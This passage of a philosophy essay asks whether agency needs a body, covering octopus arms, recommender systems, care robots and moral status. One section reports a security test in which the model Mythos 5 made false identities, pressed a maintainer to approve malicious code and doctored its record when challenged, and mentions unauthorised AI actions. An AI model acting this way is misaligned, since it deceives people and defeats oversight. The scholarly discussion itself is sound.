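- Adaptivity: the system learns from earlier interactions and adjusts what it does.

A self-driving car's route planner might receive data about an obstacle ahead and change the route without input from the driver. This would make it an agent on Floridi and Sanders's account.

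Figà-Talamanca thinks the criteria are too broad because an octopus's arm also meets them. The arms contain about three-fifths of the animal's nervous system. When an octopus fetches food, the arm itself determines where to bend. Its stored patterns of movement seem to come from practice, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Yet the arm is not an agent in its own right. People can describe its movement as fetching only because the arm brings food to the octopus's mouth. If a severed arm made the same movement, an observer might see only a twitch.

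On this view, something has functional unity if it both generates its own goals and pursues them. A whole octopus has functional unity, but neither its arm nor its brain has it alone. Figà-Talamanca argues that AI systems are like the arm. A route planner is "driving" only because someone in the car wants to get somewhere, and a recommender system's behaviour makes sense only in relation to a consumer who wants something.

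If this objection succeeds, it shows that the three criteria are not sufficient for agency, but not that a body is necessary. An octopus arm has a body, with muscles, suckers and nerves, but falls short of agency because it lacks goals of its own. A program that generated and pursued its own goals would have functional unity without a body.

More recent lists also leave out the body. Fourie reports that Leonard Dung characterises agency by five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A body is most likely to matter for efficacy, roughly the power to affect one's surroundings, since a robot can move a cup and a recommender system can't, though a program that controls bank transfers can affect far more than most robots. Leaving embodiment off a list doesn't prove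 that it is unnecessary, but these lists show that one can describe large differences between agents without mentioning bodies. Someone who wants to add embodiment should therefore explain what it contributes that the other dimensions miss.

Kagan and colleagues propose a necessary condition that is deliberately neutral about what a system is made of. They sort systems by how they process information. If I(t) is the input at time t, R(t) the output and ε(t) random noise, the simplest systems follow

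R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t)

An electrical resistor is an example. It scales its input by α but doesn't otherwise change it. The next class of systems follows

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

where T is a fixed rule that can filter or reshape the input and can draw on a memory of earlier inputs. In the highest class, the rule T itself changes as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues think that only systems in this class can be agents, though not all of them are.

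By this standard, a recommender that keeps learning from the results of its recommendations could be a candidate for agency, while a copy with frozen parameters probably could not. The two may run on identical servers, so the difference between them doesn't depend on a body.

### Software agents over long tasks and borrowed goals

Software agents now pursue a goal through many steps and change their methods as they go. People who think agency requires a body can no longer say, as they long could, that programs without bodies only answer questions or pick items from lists.

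Fourie recounts a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models for dangerous capabilities. During a cyber-security exercise, Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model, looked up the people who maintained a piece of software and created several false identities. It tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The model kept to one aim throughout and worked partly through other people, as a corporation does.

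Fourie also points to security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions in the outside world. According to Fourie, nobody has attributed these actions to any particular agent, whether the company as a whole or the developers who set up the tests. In a more controlled setting, GPT-6 Astra could solve most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, although it had to discover each game's goal by exploring.

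These cases show that software can pursue an aim through many steps without a body, but not how reliably such agents complete ordinary work. Games are simpler than most jobs, and the Mythos 5 episode took place during cyber-security testing, where people are more likely to report dramatic failures than dull ones. Fourie describes the episode as anecdotal evidence that AI systems adopt instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goal it was given.

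Following Figà-Talamanca's argument, one could reply that the agents' goals were not their own. People set the exercise, and Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal they had given it. The false identities would then be like the bend in the octopus's arm, a clever means to an end that came from elsewhere.

The comparison is imperfect because the arm doesn't do things the octopus would want it to stop doing, whereas the AI systems in the reported incidents did things nobody had authorised. We also can't always interpret an AI system's behaviour as carrying out its user's wishes. Crook argues that recommenders often lead people to watch more than they want to. Figà-Talamanca could answer that such a recommender serves the company that chose watch time as its target. That is probably right about the recommender, but many human employees also work towards a target someone else chose, and they are still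 agents.

Even if borrowed goals disqualify a system from being an agent, having a body wouldn't help, because a welding robot's goals are as borrowed as a recommender's. The reply therefore doesn't support the idea that agents need arms or wheels. It fits better with the biological view that an agent's goals must come from maintaining itself.

### Care systems with and without robots

In practice, robots may still be given more to do than software without a body. The health-care review *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* found that systems with robots reached the upper levels of its four-level agency scale more often than systems without them. The review defines agency narrowly, as a system's demonstrated authority to select, prepare, trigger or carry out an action that matters for a patient's care.

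| Level | What the system does | Systems with robots | Systems without robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data | 1 | 3 |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends, while people decide | 6 | 61 |
| A2 | Prepares or triggers an action that a person must authorise or supervise | 6 | 8 |
| A3 | Acts within set rules without immediate confirmation | 3 | 5 |

The odds of reaching the upper two levels were 9 to 7 for the systems with robots and 13 to 64 for the rest, which gives the review's odds ratio:

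(9 × 64) / (7 × 13) ≈ 6.33

If there were no association, a result this extreme would occur in only about two of every thousand samples. But a strong association doesn't mean a robot body is necessary, and 13 systems reached the upper levels without one. The highest level includes five of these systems and three robots. One of the five, DOMUS, controls devices around a patient's home.

The association may partly result from how the reviewers chose the systems. They included a robot only if it belonged to a larger design that connected sensing with functions such as monitoring, decisions or action, and they warn against applying the figures to health-care robots in general. Engineers also probably build a robot because they already want a system that acts, in which case the system's purpose would explain both its body and its high level.

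The levels measure what people allow a system to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A capable program that is only allowed to advise doctors scores A1. The figures are clear evidence that authority to act doesn't require a robot body. But someone who thinks agency requires self-maintenance could accept all the figures and still deny that any of the 93 systems is an agent.

### How people recognise agents

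Many people find it obvious that a dog is an agent and a server rack is not. Psychologists have studied what prompts such judgements, and their results are relevant to how reliable the judgements are.

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening like a door. When they asked one group to write down what had happened, nearly everyone told a story about living characters, often with the larger triangle as a bully. The shapes' movements were enough to prompt these stories, even though the shapes had no faces or limbs.

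Infants seem to make similar judgements before they can talk. In a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, one-year-olds repeatedly watched a circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it moved straight to the other circle, even though they had not seen it take the straight path before. Infants usually look longer at what surprises them, so Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had expected the circle to take a sensible route to its goal.

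To recognise an agent, people seem to need to see something that starts its own movements and appears to be heading somewhere, but neither experiment suggests that it must be flesh or a living thing. Crook accordingly allows that a virtual body can prompt people to recognise an agent. Ciaunica (2026) notes in *(Dis)Embodied Joint Agency in Human-Artificial Agents Interactions* that people are also quick to see human qualities in machines. A recommender, however, gives them almost nothing to see.

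Fields and Levin think this is a general weakness. They write that people are very good at recognising agency in physical movement and social life, but "poor at recognizing intelligence in novel guises". They add that any estimate of a system's intelligence is also an IQ test for the observer. Scientists have traditionally tried to credit animals with as little intelligence as the evidence allows, but Fields and Levin reject this rule because underestimating a system is a mistake too.

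Crook explains why the weakness could be harmful. He distinguishes recognising an agent from negotiating it, by which he means continuing to achieve one's own goals while dealing with it. A visible body helps people recognise an agent, but the traits that make an agent hard to negotiate, such as how fast it learns and how flexibly it pursues its goals, are often invisible. In animals and people, these traits usually come with a visible body, whereas a recommender system is hard both to recognise and to negotiate.

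Crook calls a system adversarial towards someone if it behaves as if it were maximising a quantity that depends on that person acting against their higher-order goals, which are the goals they would choose on reflection. Suppose a woman decides to go to bed at 11 p.m. but keeps watching recommended videos until 1 a.m. If the recommender's success depends on her staying up like this, it is adversarial towards her, even if it has no representation of her bedtime and nobody intended to harm her.

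Crook says the recommender's unusual combination of features can explain the harm only if the harm depends partly on the user's failure to recognise what she is dealing with. Suggestive evidence that it does comes from studies in which people responded differently to the same system when researchers described it differently. Researchers could test this more directly by telling a random half of a platform's users that a goal-seeking system was choosing their videos, then comparing how often each half watched longer than they had planned.

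Even if Crook is wrong about the harm, the psychology weakens one reason for thinking that agents need bodies. An invented example shows how much. Suppose that people notice 90 per cent of agents with bodies but only 10 per cent of agents without them, and wrongly see an agent in 5 per cent of things that aren't agents. Before anyone looks, a system is as likely as not to be an agent. If people look at a system with a body and see no agent, the probability that it is one falls from 50 per cent to

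0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10 per cent

If the system has no body, the probability falls only to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49 per cent

Their impression of the system without a body would provide almost no evidence. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the difference should be in this direction if people rely heavily on visible movement.

This doesn't show that bodiless agents exist. Even if people might be bad at detecting them, there might be none to detect. The film also shows that people make the opposite mistake, seeing agency where there is none, as when they see triangles on a screen as bullying. And the argument doesn't affect the biological view, because defenders of that view appeal to how organisms produce and maintain themselves, not to how agents look.

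### Moral status

Some philosophers tie moral status to agency, so whether software can be an agent matters a great deal to them. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) gives three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person: agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness. On this account, a system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward found the evidence about AI systems at the time inconclusive, but argues that if some were persons, it might be wrong to try to control them and align them with human aims.

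Ward leaves open whether a person needs a body and whether a virtual one would be enough. Ward suggests a body may matter because it helps a creature form a boundary between itself and the world. An animal has to tell the changes it causes from the changes that happen to it. If that is why bodies matter, a software agent might get some of the same benefit by keeping track of which files it had changed and which ones someone else had changed.

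Bare agency seems insufficient for moral status. If it were enough, bacteria would have moral status on the biological account, companies on List's, and route planners and perhaps octopus arms on Floridi and Sanders's. People who ground moral status in agency therefore usually need a richer kind, such as the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them, which a robot body would not provide. Ward includes that ability under self-awareness and knew of no tests for it in AI systems.

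Kagan and colleagues recommend using the same words for any two systems that process information in the same way, whatever they are made of, but say this doesn't imply that the systems have equal moral status. Moral status may depend on which properties a system has and how many. Someone who thinks it depends on the capacity to suffer could accept that software agents are agents and still hold that people owe them nothing.

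If moral status rests on a rich form of agency, and that form doesn't require a manipulable body, then whether a program has limbs is no reason to grant or deny it moral status. Suppose engineers ran a program in a humanoid robot for a year and then moved it, with its goals and memories intact, to a data centre. Many people would probably feel less concern for it after the move, but on this view they would be justified only if the program had lost some ability that its agency depended on.
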